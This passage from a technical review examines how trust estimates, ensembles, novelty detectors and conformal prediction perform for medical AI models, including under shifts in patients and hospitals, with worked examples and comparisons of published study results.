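### Better predictions and better warnings

An ensemble can lower the AURC by making fewer errors or by ranking its errors better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the AURC because it reflects both. They point out that a method that changes the predictor also changes which errors there are to find. A method that makes the predictor worse may raise the AUROC for error detection by adding errors that are easy to spot.

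Their comparison of ConfidNet with dropout shows that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first. On two collections of everyday photographs, ConfidNet had the higher AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. But averaging over dropout runs made the predictor more accurate, and dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both collections (0.0052 against 0.0053, and 0.067 against 0.073).

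A combined score doesn't show whether the predictions or the trust estimates improved. The made-up predictor in the first section had three errors in ten and an AURC of 0.141. A predictor with one error in ten and random trust estimates would have a lower, and therefore better, expected AURC of 0.10. That ranking suits a hospital choosing between complete systems, since the second predictor has the lower error rate at any retention of 40% or more. But it would mislead a hospital choosing a trust estimate to add to its existing predictor.

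A partial correction is to subtract the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same errors would have. This leaves 0.076 for the first predictor and 0.09 for the second, which reverses their order. A cleaner test compares trust estimates on the same predictions. The retinal comparison did this with the ensemble's spread and the confidence of its averaged prediction, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain why the spread did worse.

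The AURC also gives the most weight to errors in the most trusted predictions. With n patients ranked from most to least trusted, an error in position r adds roughly ln(n ÷ r) ÷ n. An error 1% of the way down the ranking therefore counts about 44 times as much as one 90% of the way down.

This matters for the Pap smear study. Ranked by confidence among the 917 pooled predictions, the single network's most confident error was about 169th and the ensemble's was about 669th. On the pooled predictions, that difference alone lowers the AURC by about 0.0015, while the whole reported improvement was 0.0023. The AURC did fall in all five parts of the data that Albzour and Lam tested separately, so one lucky image is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

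For a hospital that can defer only a tenth of its patients, the error rate at 90% retention is more relevant than the AURC. The retinal ensemble's spread still gave a higher error rate than plain confidence in eight of the nine combinations, by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. In the ninth, glaucoma with the general-purpose network, the error rates were almost equal (14.4% for spread and 14.5% for confidence), even though the AURCs were 0.106 and 0.078.

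### What test-time augmentation improved

The AURC counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, which can distort results for rare diseases. About 4% of the photographs labelled for macular degeneration in the benchmark's source datasets show the disease. A program that always answered "no disease" would have an AURC equal to the share of diseased eyes in the test set. If that share was below 12.6%, the AURC for the general-purpose network's plain confidence, the program would score better than the network despite missing every case.

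The same distortion may explain a strange result for the network trained on retinal photographs. Test-time augmentation lowered its AURC for macular degeneration from 0.162 to 0.072, but its AUROC for separating diseased from healthy eyes also fell, from 0.883 to 0.810. Jebeli and colleagues had given the rarer class more weight in training, which tends to inflate predicted risks and cause false alarms. Averaging predictions over altered copies of each photograph probably pulled some of those risks back below 50%, so the model would make fewer errors in total despite being worse at telling the two groups apart.

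Test-time augmentation seems to have improved the general-purpose network's predictions themselves. The error rate at 90% retention fell from 18.6% to 12.2%. Even if half of the deferred photographs had wrong predictions, the error rate across all photographs would be about 16% with augmentation. Without it, the overall rate must have been at least 18.6%, provided that the deferred 10% of photographs contained at least 10% of the errors.

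The ranking probably improved too. Deferring cases at random gives an AURC equal to the overall error rate. On the same assumptions, the AURC was at most 43% of that rate with altered copies and at least 58% with plain confidence. But a higher cut-off for "disease" might have removed many of the false alarms using only a single run, and the benchmark does not include that comparison.

Diabetic retinopathy shows the opposite pattern. With the general-purpose network, averaging predictions over altered copies raised the AUROC for detecting the disease from 0.792 to 0.806, but the spread of those predictions was worse than plain confidence at ranking errors. A hospital could have used the averaged prediction and ignored the spread.

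### Earlier tests and a fair baseline

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, had already found that plain confidence was hard to beat on medical images. They compared nine trust estimates, none from a deep ensemble. The table shows AURCs on test images like those used for training.

| Trust estimate | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Cell microscopy | Lung nodules |
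|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.153 | 0.0054 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Confidence averaged over dropout runs | 0.149 | 0.0054 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| ConfidNet | 0.151 | 0.0058 | 0.219 | 0.058 |
| Averaged confidence after training with an option to abstain | 0.144 | 0.0061 | 0.075 | 0.040 |

Averaging over dropout runs was the best method overall when Bungert and colleagues included changed conditions, but its advantage was small. The method in the last row had the largest gains, though it did worse than plain confidence on skin lesions. It changes the training but still uses confidence as the trust estimate, so some of the improvement may come from a more accurate predictor.

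Some studies may underrate plain confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found that software often rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, which creates ties among the most confident predictions. For one network on everyday photographs, the AUROC for finding errors was 0.859 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.949 at 64-bit precision. On microscope images of lymph nodes, 32 bits were enough, but 16 bits lowered the AUROC from 0.964 to 0.886. Calculating the probabilities at higher precision avoids the problem and requires no retraining.

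### When calibration is the measure

The best method can also depend on the measure of calibration. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, compared eight techniques on signals from optical pulse sensors, the kind found in smartwatches. One task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The table shows results for the smaller of their two networks. Isotonic regression is a recalibration method that replaces each predicted probability with the frequency observed among patients with similar predictions, without reversing the order of any patients.

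| Method | AUROC for the disease | ECE | Gap between entropy and error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.81 | 0.122 | 0.060 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.82 | 0.071 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.83 | 0.076 | 0.043 |
| Dropout with isotonic regression | 0.82 | 0.048 | 0.124 |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.83 | 0.062 | 0.126 |

Dropout with isotonic regression had the best ECE, while the plain ensemble had the best score in the last column. As Bench and colleagues recognise, that column is a poor guide because entropy and error rate are different quantities. Calibrated predictions made with 90% confidence are wrong 10% of the time but have an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the measure penalises perfect calibration.

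They also calculated the ECE separately for recordings with and without atrial fibrillation, and the recalibrated methods then looked much worse. For dropout with isotonic regression, it was 0.338 with the disease and 0.229 without it. But even a well-calibrated predictor can score badly when the recordings are split this way. If it correctly gives a group of patients a 70% risk, its answer of "disease" is 100% accurate among those who have the disease and 0% accurate among those who do not, so its 70% confidence matches neither accuracy. A split by age or hospital would avoid this problem, because it does not use the outcome.

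The study did not test how well the methods rank errors. Its test recordings for atrial fibrillation came from only 24 people, five of whom did not have the condition. Its clearest result for ensembles is again slightly better prediction, with the AUROC rising from 0.81 to 0.83 for one network and from 0.84 to 0.86 for the other.

### Requirements and costs

A small gain may still be worthwhile if the hospital has the access and data a method needs and can afford to run it. The table's run counts for altered copies and dropout come from the retinal benchmark, and M is the number of ensemble members.

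| Approach | Access needed | Extra data | Cost of one prediction | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | Predicted probabilities | None | 1 run | Score for the top answer | None |
| Temperature scaling | Logits or probabilities | Labelled patients | 1 run | Rescaled probabilities | None |
| Test-time augmentation | Ability to run the model on altered images | None | 20 runs | Average and spread | None |
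| Monte Carlo dropout | Control of the network's units | None | 50 runs | Average and spread | None |
| Last-layer ensemble | Internal features and training data | None beyond the training data | 1 run plus M small layers | Average and disagreement | None |
| Deep ensemble | Training data and the means to train M networks | None beyond the training data | M runs | Average and disagreement | None |
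| Distilled student | The ensemble's predictions | Cases for distillation, with or without labels | 1 run | Average, and disagreement if trained for it | None |
| ConfidNet | Internal features and probabilities | Labelled patients, including errors | 1 run plus a small network | Estimated probability of the true diagnosis | None |
| Flow or autoencoder | None | Records like the training data | 1 run of a separate model | Novelty score | None, unless conformal calibration limits false alarms |
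| Split conformal prediction | Predicted probabilities | Labelled calibration patients | 1 run | Set of possible diagnoses | Average coverage, if patients are exchangeable |
| Selective classification with a tested threshold | Predictions and a trust estimate | Labelled calibration patients | 1 run with plain confidence | An answer or a deferral | Limit on the error rate among retained cases, with a stated chance of failure, for patients from the same population |

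## Do the warnings still work when patients or hospitals change?

Most of the comparisons so far tested trust estimates on patients from the same sources as the training data. For other patients, Goetz and colleagues warn that methods for selecting trustworthy predictions may have "similar failure modes to the predictive model itself", so they could give the least protection to the patients who need it most. They therefore advise against relying on these methods alone in medium- and high-risk uses, and want a clinician involved whenever a prediction directly affects a patient.

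The argument is strongest for a trust estimate that uses the predictor's own features and training data. Training adjusts a network's confidence about the training patients but barely constrains its confidence about anyone else, so for an unfamiliar patient, both the prediction and the confidence are untested.

A checker can avoid this problem if it relies on something the change does not affect. A rule that rejects a heart rate of 800 beats per minute works in every hospital. A novelty detector can flag an unusual record without using outcomes, so it may still work where the link the predictor learned between inputs and outcomes no longer holds. A test on newly labelled patients from the hospital itself does not depend on the old data.

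How well a detector works also depends on the kind of shift. Covariate shift changes the inputs, so a detector can look for unusual ones. In label shift, the mix of patients changes but each patient still resembles some of the training patients, so scoring one patient at a time won't show anything unusual. In concept shift, the inputs may not change at all. For example, two hospitals could have patients with identical records but different outcomes, perhaps because one hospital has a better treatment. Any score calculated from the records would be the same at both hospitals, even if the predictor were right at one and wrong at the other, so detecting the difference requires data on outcomes.

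### Unfamiliar patients in intensive care

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested whether trust estimates change for unfamiliar intensive-care patients. Their models predicted death in hospital using data from a patient's first 48 hours in the unit. They used MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. For each stay, they calculated six statistics, such as the mean and the minimum, for 14 measurements over seven time windows, giving 588 features.

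The comparison covered plain confidence (with and without temperature scaling), Monte Carlo dropout, variational weights, and deep, bootstrap and anchored ensembles. It also included two novelty detectors, an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, which fits a bell curve that varies mainly along a few combinations of features. AUROC here measures how well a score separates unfamiliar patients from ordinary test patients.

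To imitate data errors, the researchers picked one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record. They repeated this with 100 different features. A useful score should separate the corrupted records more easily as the values become more extreme. But for most models, the AUROC for detecting corrupted records fell far below 0.5, meaning the models were more confident about the corrupted records than about the originals. The exceptions were the anchored ensemble, the variational network and the two novelty detectors. However, the variational network predicted poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 for death on MIMIC-III, while the other predictive models scored between 0.83 and 0.85.

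To imitate a new kind of patient, the researchers left a group out of the training data and brought it back for testing. They defined the groups by age, sex, ethnicity, type of admission or diagnosis, such as epilepsy or acute kidney failure. The scores picked out newborns, who differed from the adult training patients on more features than any other group did, but failed on all the other groups. The novelty detectors failed on those groups too, though less badly.

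A missing warning matters only if the predictor works less well for the new group, as it did for emergency admissions. When the researchers left these patients out of training, the AUROC for predicting their deaths was only 0.71 to 0.74, and the trust estimates were barely better than chance at recognising them. A unit that began admitting emergency patients would have received worse predictions with little warning.

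Swapping the databases gave the opposite mismatch, since the patient records looked different but the mortality models worked well on both databases. Records from MIMIC-III and eICU hardly overlapped when the researchers plotted them together, and the novelty detectors were the best at telling them apart. A detector that flagged every patient from the other database would have correctly identified where they came from, but it would have deferred mostly sound predictions.

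In an earlier study using MIMIC-III data, Meijerink and colleagues found that ensembles were best at ranking predictions for ordinary test patients but poor at flagging unfamiliar patients. An autoencoder was better at flagging them.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Rising confidence on absurd values follows from the way most networks work. Their usual building block is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible patients into regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. As one feature grows, the patient eventually enters a region that has no further boundary in that direction. From there on, the gap between the two logits is:

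gap = a + bx

Here x is the feature, and a and b are constants. Unless b is zero, the gap keeps growing with x and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose the gap in favour of death is −2 + 0.8x for high values of x, where x is a measurement in standard deviations from the average. A patient with x = 2 has a gap of −0.4, which gives a 40% risk of death and a plain confidence of 0.60. If a software error multiplies x by 10, the gap is 14 and the predicted risk is 99.9999%. Temperature scaling with T = 3 only lowers that risk to 99.1%, and if the error is a factor of 100, the risk is practically 100% even after scaling.

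An ensemble does not help if its members extrapolate in the same direction. For example, five networks could have the same constant, −2, and slopes of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. At x = 2, their risks range from 27% to 45%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Their disagreement almost vanishes at x = 20, where all five risks are above 99.9% and the standard deviation is about 0.01 points. If the fourth network had a slope of −0.1 instead, its risk at x = 20 would be 2%, and the standard deviation would be 39 points.

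Ensemble members that learn from the same patients usually agree on the direction, because the data determine it. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that the anchored ensemble did better because each member's random anchor pulls it towards a different solution. That diversity seems to make predictions of death slightly worse, since the anchored ensemble had an AUROC of 0.837 on MIMIC-III, against 0.847 for the ordinary one.

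### Detectors that do better

Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated these tests in 2023 with newer detectors, two more network designs and more recent versions of the databases. They compared seven density-based detectors with 17 scores that use a trained predictor. The table shows some of the results for models trained on MIMIC-IV. In the care-unit column, the training patients had all started in the cardiovascular unit and the unfamiliar patients had started elsewhere. In the age column, the training patients were over 70 and the unfamiliar patients were younger.

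| Score | eICU patients | Other care units | Younger patients | One feature × 10 | One feature × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence, simple network | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.457 | 0.218 |
| Plain confidence, residual network | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.231 |
| Plain confidence, transformer | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 | 0.484 | 0.629 |
| Mahalanobis distance, residual network | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 | 0.724 | 0.854 |
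| Autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 | 0.764 | 0.866 |

An AUROC of 0.134 means that if we pick one patient at random from each database, the simple network is more confident about the unfamiliar one 87% of the time. Temperature scaling barely changed the AUROC (0.133). The Mahalanobis distance came from a predictor with the same kind of overconfidence, but it separated the databases almost perfectly. So that predictor's internal features still contained evidence that these patients were unusual, even though its final probabilities didn't reflect it. This is the best counterexample to the shared-failure argument, because a checker built on the same network detected the unfamiliar patients when the predictor's own confidence did not.

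The transformer was much less overconfident, although its confidence still rose in some directions away from the data in a simple two-dimensional example. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the lower overconfidence to its attention layers. Its normalization steps may also help, because they limit the size of its internal values.

No detector did well on younger patients, and all of them struggled to detect records in which a feature had been multiplied by 10. The multiplication test may be slightly unfair, because a value of zero stays at zero, so some of the "corrupted" records would be unchanged. A detector that does well on one change can also fail on another. A normalizing flow separated the databases perfectly when trained on eICU, but it scored 0.318 on the care units in MIMIC-IV, well below chance.

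SNGP, which builds a measure of distance from the training data into the predictor, has also outperformed an ensemble. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* compared four SNGP transformers with an ensemble of eight ordinary transformers on MIMIC-III. Both predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.85. The researchers then replaced entries in patients' records with random numbers or with real entries from other patients, and flagged records whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

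| Altered records missed | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.62% | Under 0.7% |
| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

The threshold also flagged 30% of the unaltered records, and flagging records at random at that rate would have missed 70% of the altered ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records contain entries from other patients. SNGP would flag about eight of them and the ensemble about seven, but each would also flag 297 ordinary records. A clinician would hardly notice the difference between the two methods. According to the paper, its altered patients also may not resemble any real ones.

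*Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (Xu, Wang and Fan, 2026) extends the idea behind the autoencoder. The method rebuilds the input image from two layers of a network and uses the difference between the two versions as the score. Any reconstruction loses some detail, even for familiar images, and comparing two of them probably cancels part of that loss. For a glaucoma detector, the score recognised unfamiliar images consistently better than the alternatives did, across several collections that differed increasingly from the training images. This result does not show whether the score also identifies wrong diagnoses.

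### Coverage when the mix of patients changes

A change in prevalence alone can break conformal prediction's guarantee, even if no patients are unfamiliar. Suppose a hospital aims for 90% coverage, and its prediction sets contain the true answer for 95% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones. At a prevalence of 20%, total coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets the target. The table shows how total coverage changes with prevalence if healthy and ill patients each look the same as before.

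| Prevalence | Coverage, healthy | Coverage, ill | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 70% | 93.75% |
| 20% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

A method designed to give 90% coverage would give only 82.5% in a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill. In a screening programme, coverage would rise to 93.75%, and the system would appear to have improved even though it still missed 30% of ill patients.

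How low coverage of the ill can go depends on the prevalence. If the error rate is α, at most a share α of all patients have sets without the true answer. In the worst case, all of them are ill. With prevalence π, this gives a limit that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, call a weak floor:

coverage of ill patients ≥ 1 − α ÷ π

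For α = 10% and a prevalence of 22.8%, as in the study's group of lung cancer patients, the guaranteed minimum is 56%. At a prevalence of 5%, the formula gives a negative number, so a system could miss every ill patient and still meet its 90% coverage guarantee.

### A collapse in kidney disease

Coverage can fall much further when the inputs change too. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease, using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, with 60 set aside for calibration and 61 for testing. The coverage target was 90%. Eniolade then applied the models to 97 Boston patients in a small demonstration version of MIMIC-IV.

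| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Patients given exactly one label, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.803 | 0.237 | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.247 | 99% |
| Support vector machine | 0.918 | 0.216 | 94% |
| Random forest | 0.967 | 0.206 | 80% |
| XGBoost | 0.967 | 0.227 | 47% |

All five models separated sick from healthy patients perfectly in the Vellore test set, with an AUROC of 1.00. In Boston the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, close to guessing. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not a validation, and the conditions were certainly harsh. Seven of the 24 features did not exist in the Boston data, so each patient received a typical value from Vellore instead. (Missing measurements are a common difference between hospitals, and *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) studies their effect on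 coverage.)

The fall in the share of patients with kidney disease, from 62.5% in Vellore to 23.7% in Boston, cannot explain the collapse in coverage. The Naive Bayes prediction sets left out the true diagnosis for only 1.6% of the Vellore test patients. Even if none of those patients had kidney disease, the change in prevalence alone would have left coverage in Boston above 96%.

The logistic regression model gave all 97 patients the same label and was right about 23 of them, exactly the number who had kidney disease, so it seems to have diagnosed everyone with the disease. A mismatch between measurements could explain this. In the Vellore data, albumin is a grade from 0 to 5 for protein in the urine, and a high grade suggests kidney damage. Hospital laboratories also measure albumin in the blood, where about 4 grams per decilitre is normal. If the blood value was entered for the Boston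 patients, a normal result would have been treated as a high urine grade, and every healthy patient would have looked seriously ill. That would be a data preparation error rather than a difference between patients, but a hospital that installs a model from elsewhere could make the same mistake.

A hospital can calculate coverage only after it knows the true diagnoses, so coverage can't be the immediate alarm that Eniolade suggests. Even a fall from 0.97 to 0.22 would not show at once that a model was outside its valid range. The hospital can see the size of the prediction sets immediately, and for XGBoost this would have helped, because the share of patients with an empty set rose from 3% to 53%. But logistic regression and naive Bayes gave nearly everyone a single label, so a rule that sent all other patients to a clinician would have referred almost no one.

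### The same disruption, with very different losses

A hospital may want to predict which of its models will lose coverage. Lee (2026) studied this problem in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, using supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic rather than patient data. The records cover eight prediction tasks that went through the same disruption, which medical studies rarely offer. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July and tested them on later ones, repeating this with 50 random seeds.

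| Predicted item | Coverage before | Coverage after | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |

In a comparison using only pre-pandemic records, no task lost more than 2 points. The pandemic-era models for the three worst tasks became more confident as their coverage fell sharply, as the intensive-care models did with corrupted data. Someone monitoring only the average entropy of the predictions would have thought the models were improving.

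Standard statistical tests for distribution shift found a change in all eight tasks, but its size had almost no relation to the loss of coverage (a correlation of at most 0.19). Lee found that the loss was much more closely related to how heavily a model depended on a single feature. Across 16 tasks, eight of them from other fields, the top feature's share of the model's total feature importance had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss. In two of the worst tasks, the top feature was a document number, and only 2% of those numbers appeared in both the training and test periods. A clinical model that relied heavily on a ward or scanner code might fail in the same way.

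However, the measure worked mainly for boosted decision trees such as XGBoost. In the supply-chain tasks, the correlation was only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks. The measure also gave a false alarm for the sales office, where the top feature had 43% of the importance but most of its values stayed in use.

### A limit on the loss

Lee takes a mathematical limit on the loss of coverage from work by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) on conformal prediction beyond exchangeability. The limit uses the total variation distance, d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

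Take the scores of the true diagnoses at the old and new hospitals. A prediction set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that score is at most the threshold q. This is a single event, so its probability can differ between the hospitals by at most d. At the old hospital the probability is at least 1 − α, which gives:

coverage at the new hospital ≥ 1 − α − d

In the made-up example, raising the prevalence from 20% to 50% replaces 30% of the patients with patients from the other group, so d is at most 0.30. The bound guarantees coverage of at least 60%, and the actual coverage was 82.5%.

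The bound is often too loose to be useful. For the sales office task, the scores before and after the disruption barely overlapped (d was at least 0.99), so the bound gave no useful guarantee, yet coverage stayed at 99.9%. Calculating d also requires the scores of the true diagnoses, and a hospital that has those can measure coverage directly. The formula is more useful for planning. For example, a hospital that expects a small change and can argue that d is below 0.03 knows that coverage will stay above 87%.

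### Recalibrating with local patients

The most reliable fix is to reset the threshold using labelled patients from the new hospital. The guarantee then holds again, however the new hospital differs from the old one, as long as those patients and later ones there are exchangeable.

Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, applied conformal prediction to models that predict death from sepsis using gene activity in the blood. They used four patient groups from separate studies, 936 people in all, and repeatedly trained and calibrated on three groups and tested on the fourth. For comparison, they also set the threshold using outcomes from the fourth group. Any loss of coverage that remained would suggest a problem with the conformal method rather than an effect of the change in patients.

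Collecting the outcomes can be difficult. The smallest of the four groups had 35 patients, nine of whom died. At a 10% error rate, a separate threshold for patients who die requires at least nine deaths, so calibration would have used all nine and left none for testing.

Li and colleagues had this problem with lung cancer. They divided patients from the new setting into three sets. They used the first to correct the predicted risks for the new prevalence, the second to set the conformal threshold, and the third to measure how many patients with the event the system would clear without review. The correction adds the same number to every logit so that the average predicted risk matches the observed event rate. If the number is −1, for example, a risk of 30% becomes 14%.

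After the correction, the system sent fewer patients to clinicians because it cleared more of them, including some who had the event. The large majority of patients did not have the event, so the threshold depended mainly on them, and overall coverage could stay near its target while the system missed more patients who did have the event. When Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for each outcome, the system cleared fewer patients with the event, but only because it sent nearly everyone to a clinician. The hospital would have needed more patients with known events before it could safely reduce the workload.

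If only the prevalence has changed, separate thresholds for ill and healthy patients can work without new labels. Coverage is at least 90% in each group, so it is at least 90% overall for any mix of the two. This requires ill patients at the new hospital to look like ill patients at the old one, which the hospital cannot confirm without some labels.

### Weighting the old patients

If the distribution of inputs has changed but patients with the same inputs still have the same risk, a hospital can keep the old calibration set and give its patients different weights. The weight of a patient with inputs x is the density ratio:

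w(x) = how common x is at the new hospital ÷ how common x is at the old one

The threshold is then the smallest score such that calibration patients at or below it account for at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's weight, much as the ordinary method counts n + 1 patients instead of n.

Suppose 10% of patients at the old hospital are over 80, and 30% at the new one. The weights are 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3 for patients over 80 and 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78 for the rest. A calibration set of 90 younger and 10 older patients has a total weight of 100, and adding a new patient over 80 makes it 103. For 90% coverage, the calibration patients at or below the threshold need a total weight of at least 92.7, so those above it can have at most 7.3. If the highest scores all belong to older patients, only two can be above the threshold, so the threshold is the 98th smallest score. Without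 weights, it would be the 91st. The higher threshold produces larger prediction sets, which is appropriate if the predictor is worse for older patients.

The guarantee requires the true density ratio, which is easy to find for one age band but harder for the intensive-care records, which had 588 features. In practice, developers estimate the ratio, often by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. Estimating the ratio requires patient records from the new hospital, but not outcomes.

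Weighting also requires the two groups of patients to overlap. If a kind of patient never appeared at the old hospital, the ratio is infinite and no weighting of the old patients can represent the new one. If that kind was very rare, the new patient's weight may exceed 10% of the total, and the method then returns every possible diagnosis, which is safe but uninformative. Since MIMIC-III and eICU records hardly overlapped, weighting would probably have helped little when a model moved between them.

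### Updating the threshold as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It changes the error rate used to calculate the threshold after every patient:

new rate = current rate + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the target error rate, γ controls how fast the method reacts, and miss is 1 if the last patient's set left out the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The rate therefore holds steady when the sets leave out the true diagnosis for one patient in ten.

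Adding up these changes over T patients gives:

average share of misses = α + (first rate − last rate) ÷ (γT)

If the rate falls below zero, the method returns every diagnosis and cannot miss the correct one, so the rate never drops much below zero. With a first rate of 0.10, the method misses at most about 11.1% of diagnoses over 1,000 patients, however the patients have changed. But this limit applies to the average over time, so the method can miss many diagnoses during a sudden change and offset them later with sets that are larger than necessary.

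It also needs to know soon whether each set was right. This is realistic when predicting death in intensive care, where most outcomes are known within days or weeks. It is much harder for mammography, where a cancer missed on one scan may be found only months later, so the threshold is always out of date. A hospital may also never learn the true diagnosis of patients it does not test further, and the patients it does test are not typical of the rest.

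In Lee's study, adaptive updating raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 47 to 72 percentage points. But on one of them, which had 459 possible answers, the average prediction set grew to include 74% to 89% of those answers. Only one of the three tasks still had sets small enough to use, and those still contained about 30% of its 45 possible answers. When a predictor can no longer tell likely answers from unlikely ones, updating the threshold can restore coverage only by including most of the possible answers, so the hospital needs a new predictor.

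## Does an average guarantee protect the individual patient?

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all patients, so coverage can be poor for some of them even if the hospital and its patients stay the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a made-up example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients, overall coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62% = 90.5%, which meets a target of 90%.

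Whether an average guarantee protects an individual patient depends on which patients the average includes. C(x) is the prediction set for a patient with data x, and y is the true diagnosis.

| Type of coverage | Definition | Patients in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(y is in C(x)) | Everyone |
| Within a group | P(y is in C(x), given that x belongs to group G) | For example, women over 80 |
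| Within a hospital | P(y is in C(x), given hospital h) | Everyone at that hospital |
| Individual | P(y is in C(x), given this exact x) | Only patients with identical data |

The last three are forms of conditional coverage. Individual coverage is closest to what a patient would expect from a promise of 95%. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% marginal coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet that guarantee, as long as those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

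### Why no method can guarantee coverage for everyone

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, had already shown that coverage cannot be guaranteed for each patient in any useful form without assumptions about how outcomes depend on patients' data. If the data include continuous measurements, a method with this guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length for almost every patient. Barber and colleagues proved that a weaker guarantee also fails, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined.

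The proof compares two populations that produce almost identical samples:

1. Choose a set of patients, B, using both their data and their outcomes. For example, B could be the patients who have a disease despite a low predicted risk. Nobody can pick them out in advance, because other patients with the same data are healthy.
2. Draw a very long list of patients from the real population and treat the list as a population of its own. With continuous measurements, no two people on the list have exactly the same data. Within the list, a patient's data therefore determine whether that patient belongs to B.
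3. B is now a group defined by data alone, so the guarantee applies to it, and coverage in B must be at least 95%.
4. A small sample from the list almost never includes the same person twice, so it looks just like a sample from the real population. With 100 patients and a list of a million, the chance of a repeat is at most about 1%. The method must therefore cover B in the real population too.

Barber and colleagues state their results for numerical outcomes, but the same argument applies to a yes-or-no diagnosis. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for groups of any size. Among patients of a given type, the prediction sets for those who are ill must then include "disease" at least 90% of the time. Healthy patients of that type have the same data, so their sets must include "disease" just as often. The same reasoning, starting from the healthy patients, shows that the sets must also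 include "no disease" at least 90% of the time. At least 80% of these patients would then get both labels.

If the guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size, a hospital can meet it by requiring much higher average coverage. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, the intervals must miss the true value for at most 0.5% of all patients (5% × 10%). Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. If blood pressure predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, this widens the interval from ±12 mmHg to ±17 mmHg. Covering every group that makes up at least 1% of patients widens it to ±21 mmHg.

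Good coverage for individual patients is still possible in practice, although the theorem rules out a guarantee. If similar patients have similar outcomes, some methods get closer to individual coverage as the data grow, but the hospital then has to rely on that assumption. Conformal calibration also does not stabilise a risk estimate that would have changed with a different training sample.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

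Coverage for each individual patient is equivalent to correct average coverage under every weighting of patients by their data. With the method in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023), the hospital can choose a shorter list of weightings. Equal weights for everyone give marginal coverage, while a weight of 1 for women over 80 and 0 for everyone else gives coverage for that group. The method replaces the single conformal threshold with a sum of adjustments, one for each listed group the patient belongs to.

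The method of Gibbs and colleagues allows groups to overlap, while Mondrian calibration does not. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as diabetes or smoking, Mondrian calibration would need a separate threshold for each of 1,024 combinations. The method of Gibbs and colleagues can instead give a guarantee for each of 20 groups, two per characteristic (patients who have it and patients who don't). The guarantee also still holds if the mix of these groups changes, as long as the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes stays the same.

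Small groups still limit the precision. In the basic version, coverage in each group is at least the target and exceeds it by at most:

number of groups ÷ ((n + 1) × the group's share of patients)

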